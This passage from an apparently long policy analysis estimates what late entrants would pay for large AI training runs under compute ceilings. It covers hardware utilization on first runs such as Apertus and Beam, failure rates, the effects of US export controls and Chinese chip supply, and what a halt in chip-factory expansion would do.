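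Future gains in efficiency will have to come from the chips, because cooling and other overheads have improved by less than 5% a year and there isn't much left to save. But Pilz and colleagues measured efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic, so their trend doesn't depend on narrower number formats, whereas the 49% figure partly does. Performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic has improved by about 40% a year, close to both estimates for efficiency.

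Better efficiency also reduces the size of the grid connection needed. If efficiency improves by 34% a year, the power needed for a 10^27 run would fall from 400 megawatts on H100s to 40 megawatts in about eight years. The power needs of the leading supercomputers have doubled every year because their owners keep adding chips, but a single run under a fixed ceiling would not require them to keep doing so.

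### Where cheap power helps

The UAE, Finland and Canada all do well in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking of places to put a data center, mainly for reasons other than cheap electricity. The UAE comes first because it builds quickly, partly thanks to officials' power to tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. Its hot climate adds only about $60 million in cooling costs over a data center's life compared with Finland, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. War is a bigger risk, since a six-month delay combined with higher construction and insurance costs would drop the UAE slightly below the United States. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's data center in the UAE.

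High construction costs can cancel the benefit of cheap power. A megawatt of capacity costs $2.4 million more to build in Oslo than in Madrid. If electricity were $30 per MWh cheaper in Oslo, a data center running at full power all year would take nine years to recover the difference. Toronto is also among the six most expensive markets in Cushman & Wakefield's guide to the United States and Canada. A late entrant that rents abroad has even less reason to look for cheap electricity, because the rent depends mostly on the supply of chips.

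Cheap power makes the most difference to someone running old chips. Electricity is about a quarter of the cost of a 10^24 run on used A100s that stay busy for three years. Cutting the electricity price from 8 cents a kilowatt-hour to 3 would lower the cost of the run from $700,000 to about $590,000, the same as on new GB300s at $6.5 million a rack. Because A100s use so much power, their owner would also need a site with a large unused grid connection.

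## How much of the hardware a new team can use

The cost estimates so far assume that a run uses 40% of its chips' peak speed for useful arithmetic, which experienced teams can achieve. In 2025 and 2026, most teams on their first large runs reported 20–33%, and some also lost a quarter to a third of their time to failures and restarts. A late entrant that gets 20% overall pays twice as much for the same run, which delays the date it can afford the run by about two years.

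### Speed and time

Utilization compares the arithmetic the model needs with what the chips could do at peak:

utilization = tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token / peak FLOP/s

According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), anyone who knows a model's design and training speed can calculate its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) without measuring anything inside the chip. Like the official FLOP counts, the MFU formula leaves out repeated calculations. *MLSYSIM* (2026) reports that Google's 2022 run on 6,144 TPUs reached 57.8% of peak with the repeats and 46.2% without them.

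Utilization is measured only while training is running. Goodput is the share of calendar time spent on training steps that end up in the finished model. Crashes, restarts and repeated work lower it. Multiplying utilization by goodput gives the share of the cluster's total capacity that went into the model.

The company Reflection trained its first open-weight model, Beam, on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average utilization of 18% and a productive share of 77%, so about 14% of the cluster's capacity went into training the model. A rough check from the model's size and training data gives 13%. Beam uses 23.4 billion weights for each of 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the cluster could have done 2.6 × 10^25 in 21.9 days at the peak speed Reflection assumes.

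### Where the capacity goes

No training run gets close to 100% of its hardware's advertised peak speed. In an Nvidia benchmark from *Democratizing AI* (2025), a GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU, reaches 82% of its peak when it only multiplies large matrices.

Most of the remaining loss comes from chips waiting for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates a 10–15% loss from exchanging data on 64 GPUs, and says a four-stage pipeline adds 15–25% idle time. Picking machines at random within the cluster can also make training on 512 GPUs two to three times slower, because network congestion delays the job's messages.

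Utilization also depends on how well the model's size suits the number of chips. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian models trained on four H100s, the mid-sized models reached 48–52% utilization. The smallest, with 160 million weights, reached only 12%, and the largest, with 6 billion, also fell well short of the mid-sized models.

Some losses come from details a new team is unlikely to look for. Reflection found that one routine took up so much of each chip that network transfers had to wait, and replacing it made each training step 10% shorter. Collecting statistics from all the GPUs originally took 15 seconds each time.

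Then there are failures. When one stops the run, the team restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, and rare ones waste more work when something breaks. A standard formula balances the two:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If saving pauses the run for 10 seconds and something fails every five hours, the team should save every ten minutes.

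Beam's cluster needed 103 recoveries. Training typically resumed within ten minutes but took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before fully recovering. Restarting on the same machines doesn't always work. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which restarting solved 23% of failures at ByteDance and 73% on a 256-GPU cluster. The other failures need repairs or spare machines.

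Slow hardware can be worse than broken hardware, because it triggers no alarm while every other chip waits for it. *MCCL* (2026) cites a finding that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

Finally, training can become unstable. The model's error jumps and doesn't come back down, and the developers have to return to an earlier checkpoint or abandon the run.

### What experienced teams achieved

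Published utilization figures were already fairly high in 2022 and 2023. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49% utilization for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on 2,048 A100s. Early teams had more trouble keeping their runs going.

The best record of how much of its hardware a new team can use comes from Meta's training of OPT-175B on 992 A100s. Meta published the engineers' logbook of the run, which few developers have done. *OPT* (2022) reports speeds of up to 147 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 47% of peak. But over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and staff removed more than 100 machines from service. The training error also diverged, and the team had to adjust the training settings during the run.

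Two years later Meta ran a much larger job more smoothly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% utilization on 8,192 H100s, and 38% on 16,384 when training on much longer texts. The run was interrupted 419 times, or once every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that automated recovery still kept productive time above 90%. ByteDance did better, with 55% utilization on 12,288 GPUs in one project and 97% productive time on 9,600 in another. So 40% overall is a reasonable figure for a leading company, and perhaps slightly low for the best.

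### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus-70B is the best-documented first attempt by a public project. Two universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it between March and early August 2025 on Alps, a general-purpose scientific supercomputer with 10,752 GH200s. They started with 2,048 of these and later used 4,096.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that arose, almost none of which had to do with the model.

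| Problem | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data on storage shared with other scientists | Speed rose and fell with other people's jobs | Moved the data to solid-state storage |
| Driver feature that moved data into GPU memory | Unpredictable slowdowns | Switched it off |
| Linux bug, first patched in 2022 but still present on Alps | Machines crashed during long jobs | Patched Nvidia's driver to avoid it |
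| Cached files left in GPU memory | GPUs ran out of memory | Cleared the files and checked for 90% free memory before each job |
| Faulty compiler library | Large jobs almost always crashed at startup | Swapped in a newer version |
| Network control messages stuck behind other traffic | Data exchange slowed as the job grew | Gave them a separate traffic class |

Several of these faults appeared only at full scale, so small trial runs would not have revealed them. Nvidia and the supercomputer's maker, HPE, helped trace them. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling, and other projects competed for the machine.

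Before the repairs, throughput on 2,048 GPUs varied widely and the run restarted often. Afterward, throughput was steady except for brief dips at predictable times. The engineers then sped up the run by combining many small network messages into fewer large ones and shifting electrical power from each GPU's memory to its processor. On 4,096 GPUs, the run processed 723 tokens a second per GPU, about 80% of the per-GPU rate in a 32-GPU test.

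The project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives the total compute as 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than the six-operations rule predicts. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, utilization is 33% and the whole run would take 59 days. The team estimates that 90 days is realistic once overheads are included. That implies the hardware is productive about 65% of the time, which lowers overall utilization to 21% of peak.

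The reported 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus leave out failures, downtime and the slow early period, so they appear to understate its cost. At $2.74 an hour, the reported hours would cost $16 million, while 90 days on 4,096 GPUs is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $24 million.

Training was otherwise stable. The one serious setback came late in the run, when the team switched to 8-bit arithmetic. Training ran 26% faster, but the error rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens in 8-bit (2% of the total), and the team went back to 16-bit.

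### Other recent first runs

The Italian company Engineering Group trained a 16-billion-weight model on up to 512 A100s. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports 21% utilization in pre-training, with a peak of 31%. Utilization fell to 8% in a later stage and lower still in post-training. The company used 250,000 GPU-hours for 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, at an estimated cost of €500,000. At the same price per operation, 10^24 FLOP would cost nearly €9 million.

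*Mecellem Models* (2026) reports median hardware utilization of 19–21% for Turkish legal models trained on H100s in a Spanish supercomputer. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says Spain's own public project started on a cluster that had not yet opened to other users, and had to cope with faulty GPUs and maintenance. Once the cluster opened, each new job had to wait in a queue.

| Run | Chips | Utilization in pre-training | Productive time |
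|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | up to 512 A100s | 21% | – |
| Mecellem | H100s | 19–21% | – |
| Apertus-70B | 4,096 GH200s | 33% | about 65% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 77% |

These numbers are not strictly comparable. The Turkish medians, for instance, exclude pauses for saving and testing, while Beam's average includes the slow period after each restart. Teams also rarely publish runs that failed, so the typical newcomer may well do worse than this table suggests.

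Small clusters are easier to use efficiently. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% utilization on 128 H100s, but a country's first big run may not match that. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, assumes 55.2% utilization, at which its least demanding scenario needs about 350 H100s. At 20%, the same run would need about 970.

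### What the gap costs

The cost formula includes every rented hour, so its efficiency figure should be utilization multiplied by the share of time that is productive. The table uses this overall share for each team to calculate the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run on H100s at $2.74 an hour.

| Share of peak overall | Example | Bill | Delay compared with 40%, at 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Experienced team | $1.9 million | – |
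| 35% | DeepSeek-V3, from its reported GPU-hours | $2.2 million | 0.4 years |
| 21% | Apertus-70B, with overheads | $3.6 million | 2.0 years |
| 20% | Twice the experienced team's bill | $3.8 million | 2.2 years |
| 14% | Beam | $5.5 million | 3.3 years |

Whether the waste is worth fixing depends on the compute ceiling. Ten engineers at $330,000 each cost $3.3 million a year. If they raised the overall share from 20% to 40%, they would save $1.9 million on a run of 10^24 FLOP, so a newcomer planning a single run might as well accept the waste. They would save $19 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $1.9 billion at 10^27 FLOP.

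### Does the gap close with practice?

Lost time seems easier to recover than lost speed. Reflection relaunched Beam's training with its accumulated repairs for the last fifth of the steps, and productive time rose from 73% to 92%. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how LLM360, an open-source research group, had hardware trouble almost every week when it trained a 65-billion-weight model on 480 GPUs. For the later models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), automatic restarts were routine, and a monitor could return a run to an earlier checkpoint if its error behaved abnormally.

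The Swiss team's second campaign shows less progress on speed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the team's engineers solved two network problems faster because they had met similar ones before. The new 70-billion-weight run still reached only 20–33% utilization, and startup, saving and stalls reduced its delivered speed by about 30%. The comparison is a little unfair because the new run used longer texts and a larger vocabulary, which slow training.

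Free software hasn't closed the gap either. The first Apertus, EngGPT2, Mecellem and Beam all used Megatron, Nvidia's open-source training software, but their hardware utilization was still well below the leaders'. A newcomer can learn from published recipes how to divide a model, but not whether its own cluster has a bad driver. Experienced staff or a well-run commercial cluster should help more, because someone has already found many of the faults.

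AI coding agents may narrow the gap faster than any of these. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes using AI to develop training software for both Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend chips, although the models it tests on Ascend have at most about a billion weights. Agents can also introduce errors that nobody notices. In *ATTUNE* (2026), which uses agents to speed up training, automatic checks caught changed settings and misaligned training data but missed a fault that stopped the chips from combining their weight adjustments, because it did not affect the first error reading. A new team without experts to catch such a fault could spend weeks training a broken model.

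Every team uses new chips less efficiently at first. Reflection's Beam and DeepSeek-V3 took about the same amount of arithmetic to pre-train and send each token through a similar fraction of their weights. DeepSeek used 2.7 million GPU-hours, while Reflection used 3.2 million on chips more than twice as fast. At the reserved rents given earlier for the H100 and B300, those hours would cost about $9 million for DeepSeek and $16 million for Reflection. DeepSeek's partial use of 8-bit arithmetic explains some of the difference. Reflection also had to deal with immature software, including an error in a key routine that turned up when it moved to Blackwell chips.

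Failures become a problem again on larger clusters. Llama 3's training had one interruption for every 51,000 GPU-hours. The next table applies that rate to 100-day runs on H100s at 40% utilization. It assumes that each interruption wastes 20 minutes, roughly the longest average consistent with 90% of Meta's training time being productive.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s | Time between interruptions | Time lost |
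|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 7 days | 0.2% |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 17 hours | 2% |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 1.7 hours | 19% |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 10 minutes | All of it |

At 10^24, a newcomer can manage with simple restarts and a few spare machines. At 10^27, restarting the whole job after each failure would leave no time to train, so the developer needs software that replaces failed chips while the others keep running. Faster chips would reduce the number needed to about 115,000 GB300s, but at Beam's failure rate, a failure would still interrupt the run every 15 minutes.

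## What export controls add to the cost

A Chinese developer that buys its own hardware pays roughly 1.5 to 8 times as much per operation as an unrestricted buyer, depending on which chips it can get. At 37% a year, hardware progress would take between about one and nearly seven years to cancel the difference. But the controls affect how many chips a developer can get more than they affect the price. A developer can get the few hundred good chips needed for a 10^24 FLOP run by almost any route, but no single route has yet supplied the hundreds of thousands needed for a 10^27 FLOP run.

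### What the rules cover

Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The main test is a chip's total processing performance, which the remote-access rule also uses. Since late 2023 a data-center chip has generally needed a license if it scores 4,800 or more, which is about 30% of an H100's score.

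Other controls limit what China can make for itself. The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking tools since 2022 and of HBM since December 2024. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

The United States loosened its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026. Officials now review applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the total performance sold to China must stay below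 half of what US customers receive. Chips that enter the United States on their way to China also incur a 25% tariff.

Few H200s arrived at first, partly because Chinese customs blocked them. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes records from May that list all of those chips as approved but not shipped. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. In July a US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (Shepardson and Freifeld). The first H200s entered China under Chinese import licenses in August. Even then, most of each company's US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

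Sales soon stopped again. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia no longer ships these products to China.

Congress may soon write tighter rules into law. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding chip measures to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills that lawmakers have agreed to include:

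- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

### Weaker chips for the controlled market

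Nvidia designed the H20 to score about 2,400, well under the threshold. By Epoch AI's figures, it offered 32% of an H100's performance per dollar in 2025. A unit of peak speed therefore cost about three times as much on an H20 as on an H100, and about seven times as much as on a GB300, or five times if the GB300 gets no extra credit for 4-bit arithmetic.

The total cost of a training run could rise by more than the chip price suggests. Epoch's ratio implies that an H20 cost about $12,000 and had 15% of the H100's speed, so a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100. Each H20 also needs a place in a server, a network connection and space in a building. If these extras cost as much per chip as they do for an H100, about $45,000 over its working life, a training run would cost 5.4 times as much on H20s as on H100s. The real figure is probably lower, because an H20 uses less power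 and needs less cooling.

The H20 is much better value than the H100 for serving models. It can move 4.0 × 10^12 bytes a second to or from memory, which is more than the H100 can, and it offers two and a half times the memory speed per dollar. If a company processes 32 tokens together, the H20 can run at up to 86% of its peak, while memory speed limits the H100 to 11%. The H20 then produces slightly more text than the H100 at less than half the price.

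Neither government has reliably kept this route open. Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the United States halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later. Beijing then urged companies to avoid the chip. Epoch estimates that H20 sales fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

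Huawei's main AI chips, the Ascend 910C and the newer 950PR, both became more expensive in 2026. TrendForce reports that the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000, and the 950PR from about 60,000 to more than 80,000. The Information reports that one cause was bulk orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which wanted to offer DeepSeek's V4 model on Huawei's chips.

The table uses those higher prices at 6.83 yuan to the dollar, and peak speeds based on Huawei's own figures.

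| Chip | Price | 16-bit peak (H100 = 1) | Price per unit of peak speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $26,000 | 1 | 1 |
| H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| Ascend 910C | $16,100 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | $11,700 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On paper, Huawei's chips cost slightly less per unit of speed than an H100 does in the United States. This assumes that the quoted 910C price covers the complete two-part chip.

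Getting that speed in practice is harder. James reports that Huawei's software is well behind CUDA, and large Chinese companies were slow to adopt the 910C. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports that they prefer the 950PR because it is more compatible with CUDA. However, Huawei markets that chip mainly for serving models. Huawei engineers have reported over 50% utilization when training a model called Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascend chips. An outside team would probably do much worse, so the estimates below assume 20%.

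Huawei also has trouble making enough chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, produces the 950PR without EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. In early 2025 the Financial Times put the yield of the 910C at close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. At 40%, the cost of each working chip includes the cost of one and a half defective ones. But SMIC's capacity is growing, from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 80,000 in 2027, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected that capacity to stop being the bottleneck.

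Memory is now the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, that figure could stay around 1% through 2028.

### The illicit market

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the price of a server with eight B300s had doubled in China, from about 4 million yuan to more than 8 million, or $1.1 million. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, puts the US price of the same server at around $400,000. Reuters had reported a smaller gap in April, with prices of about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*). Both reports attribute the rise in Chinese prices to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling.

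The legal alternatives help explain these prices. Even at $1.1 million a server, an operation on a B300 costs about the same as on an H100 bought legally in the United States in 2025, and at most a third as much as on an H20. But the buyer gets no support or repairs from Nvidia, so it needs more spare chips.

Rents have risen less than purchase prices. Pan and colleagues report that renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or $4.76 per GPU-hour. That is close to the median of $5.02 for reserved B300s elsewhere in Sarı's index. Owners who bought servers before the price doubled can still profit at that rent. A buyer who paid $1.1 million would need more than three years to recover that amount, so rents may well rise as owners replace their hardware.

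A few years ago, export controls hardly affected chip rental prices. In 2024, renting an A100 cost less in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. By June 2026, smuggled chips had become scarce enough to eliminate that discount.

### How many years each route costs

The next table compares the cost of owning each type of hardware with the cost of owning B300s bought in the United States at $550,000 a server. Ownership costs include networking, buildings and running costs. For H20s and Ascends, the lower figure applies if these other costs shrink in proportion to the chip's price, and the higher figure applies if they are the same per chip as for an H100.

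| Route | Cost multiplier | Delay at 37% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200, with the tariff | 1.7–1.8 | 1.7–1.9 years |
| H20 | 4.9–8.4 | 5.0–6.8 years |
| Ascend 910C at 20% utilization | 2.5–3.4 | 2.9–3.9 years |
| Ascend 950PR at 20% utilization | 2.8–5.0 | 3.3–5.1 years |
| B300 at illicit-market prices | 1.5–2.1 | 1.3–2.4 years |

Most of the H200's multiplier comes from its age. The tariff adds only 9% to the cost if it applies to the chip alone, or 15% if it applies to the whole server. An Ascend team that reached 40% utilization would halve its multiplier and save about two years.

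### What Chinese developers have trained

At least three Chinese developers had trained models above 10^24 FLOP by July 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24, because it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and used 32 billion weights for each one. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion weights and 13.2 trillion tokens, took about 1.1 × 10^25, and Huawei trained it entirely on its own chips.

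Cost alone can't explain why these runs were not larger. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023, and its slightly low utilization set it back only about five months. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, the same year as DeepSeek-V3, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times DeepSeek-V3's total.

Meta trained on up to 16,384 GPUs, and DeepSeek trained on 2,048. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek chose an unusually efficient design, so it needed less compute for a given result. Even on H20s, its $5.6 million run would have cost between $17 million and $30 million, which a well-funded company could still afford.

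### Enough chips for 10^24, too few for 10^27

The table shows how many chips a 100-day run needs, at 20% utilization for the Ascends and 40% for the others, and how many each route has supplied.

| Chip | For 10^24 | For 10^27 | Supply to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 290 | 290,000 | About 90,000 sold from August to October 2026 |
| H20 | 2,000 | 2 million | About 1.5 million sold in 2024–2025 |
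| Ascend 910C | 740 | 740,000 | 600,000 planned for 2026 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,200 | 1.2 million | 750,000 planned for 2026 |
| B300 (illicit) | 116 | 115,000 | Equivalent of about 14,000 in three months of 2025 |

The H200 and H20 figures are estimates based on Nvidia's sales and Epoch AI's chip prices. The plan for the 910C comes from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, and the plan for the 950PR comes from BNN Bloomberg. The last row is based on a Financial Times estimate, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*, that at least $1 billion of banned chips reached China in three months. At 4 million yuan per server, $1 billion would buy about 14,000 B300s.

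For a run at 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs less than 1% of the chips that any of these routes supplied, so controls would have to be almost perfect to prevent such a run. At 10^27, a developer would need more than three times the H200s that Nvidia sold to all of China in its best quarter under the new policy, or more 950PRs than Huawei planned to make in 2026. These chips are also spread across many companies, which need most of them to serve customers.

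A government could pool the H20s sold in China. In one cluster at 40% utilization, they would finish a 10^27 run in a little over four months. But linking 1.5 million chips would be an enormous project, and the frequent failures that already threaten a 10^27 run on H100s would be far worse. Licenses could make such a run possible sooner. By May, US officials had approved 879,000 chips, about three times as many as a 10^27 run requires.

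For a 10^25 FLOP training run, export controls raise the price more than they limit access, since the run needs only about 2,900 H200s or 7,400 Ascend 910Cs. A 10^26 FLOP run needs ten times as many chips, which only a handful of the largest Chinese companies could gather. US officials had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so any of them could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about 39 days if the chips had arrived and been installed at one site.

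### Whether controls speed up the substitutes

Critics argue that the controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* credits US policy with spurring investment in Chinese chips. When the White House reopened H200 sales, it similarly argued that supplying American chips would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called that idea a "fantasy".

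Later events mostly support Pottinger. Beijing ordered new state-funded data centers to use domestic chips at about the time the United States was loosening its rules, then kept H200s out for months. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) attributes this to years of earlier restrictions and concludes that American companies will no longer dominate the Chinese market. That may be right, but it also implies that selling more chips now would do little to slow Huawei. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, as black-market prices show, and Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market in April 2026.

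So far the substitutes aren't competing on price. Prices of Huawei's Ascend chips rose by a fifth to a third during 2026 because the company couldn't meet demand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028 over chips built with Chinese memory alone.

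After 2028 the outcome depends more on chipmaking tools than on memory. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to get more computing out of SMIC's older process. If that works, or if SMIC gets better machines, Huawei could become a serious competitor in the 2030s. That would help late entrants everywhere only modestly, because even halving Nvidia's margin would be worth six to ten months of hardware progress. For a Chinese developer now dependent on Ascends, the end of the shortage would be worth several years of progress.

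### Buyers outside China

Most other countries face no fixed limit on the chips they can buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have exempted 18 close allies and capped most other countries at about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies and agreements between governments. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, days before it was due to take effect.

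The export cap would have mattered only at the highest training-compute ceilings. A country with 50,000 H100s could have finished a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days, but a 10^27 FLOP run would have taken 19 months. Smaller buyers could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, enough to finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 17 days.

Middle powers now mostly face delays, monitoring and competition for scarce chips. Some, including Brazil and Singapore, need licenses for advanced chips under the November 2026 rule on remote access. As with a grid connection, hardware progress offsets part of the wait for a license, because a dollar buys about 17% more computation after every six months. The 25% tariff can also apply to H200s and MI325Xs that pass through the United States on their way to any foreign customer. A buyer can avoid it by choosing H100s or Blackwell chips, which fall outside the tariff's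 technical limits.

Nvidia also plans to require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for US government audits. Some governments will dislike that, but tracking could make a compute ceiling easier to enforce.

Avoiding US rules by buying Chinese hardware is difficult. In May 2025 the US government warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate its export controls, and Huawei has few to spare for export. On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If these take effect, a state might need a Chinese license to buy a complete Huawei cluster. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a newcomer could still use published Chinese models and training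 methods on whatever chips it can buy.

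## What a halt in chip-factory expansion would do

A halt in chip-factory expansion would limit how many chips are made, whereas export controls affect who gets them. If manufacturers kept making AI chips at today's rate without expanding, the world's total computing power would still roughly triple in three years. Even if all new AI chips were banned, there would still be far more existing chips than a late entrant needs for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A halt in expansion would mainly raise the price of computing and limit how far the leaders could scale up if an agreement collapsed.

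### From wafer to finished chip

AI chips start as wafers, thin discs of silicon. In a logic fab, lithography machines print the processors' circuits on the wafers, and the finest patterns require ASML's EUV machines. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. A packaging plant then mounts the processors beside their high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS.

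According to the notes to MIRI's draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, TSMC makes most AI chips with versions of its 5-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The newest chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, use its successor, the 3-nanometer process.

### Why capacity grows slowly

A new fab takes two to four years to build, partly because it needs clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. Switching manufacturers is also slow because a chip design has to fit the process that will make it. Wei estimated that a switch takes about five years, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

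Manufacturers are also afraid of building too much. CNAS reports that TSMC, like the memory makers, invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off a rush for AI chips. Wei has said it would be a disaster for TSMC to expand for demand that turned out not to be real. In July 2026 he said he believed each customer's forecast but not their total. His staff check the progress of customers' data centers to make sure TSMC's chips won't end up in storage.

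TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion and is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists three more 3-nanometer fabs, with volume production due to start at one in Taiwan in early 2027, one in Arizona later that year and one in Japan in 2028. A ban on starting new fabs would not affect these projects unless it also stopped construction already under way. A ban that took effect in December 2026 would hardly reduce output before 2029.

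### What the 2026 shortage showed

In November 2025 Wei said that demand for TSMC's advanced processes was about three times what the company could produce. Use of its 3-nanometer lines had risen from about 70% of capacity early that year to 100% or more, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. It reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom. Customers have booked its 2-nanometer lines through 2028, and booked one planned Arizona fab before construction began.

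The tightest point in the supply chain changed over time. In May 2026, CNAS described packaging as tight but easing. Two months later, Wei said that packaging was limiting his customers' growth. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging and the two newest processes were still in short supply.

The shortage raised rents much more than manufacturing costs. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 41% in six months. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise in packaging prices and eight-month waits for equipment. A chip's components other than memory together cost about 10% of its price, so a 20% increase in packaging prices would raise the chip's price by at most 2%, unless the designer added its margin to the increase.

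Wei says TSMC won't suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive that. When a manufacturer holds its price down in a shortage, it has to choose which customers to supply. TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple. When sales of H200s to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. TSMC would supply a newcomer with its own chip design only after most other customers.

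All this happened while supply was growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a halt had stopped that growth while demand kept rising, rents would almost certainly have risen further.

### Three kinds of halt

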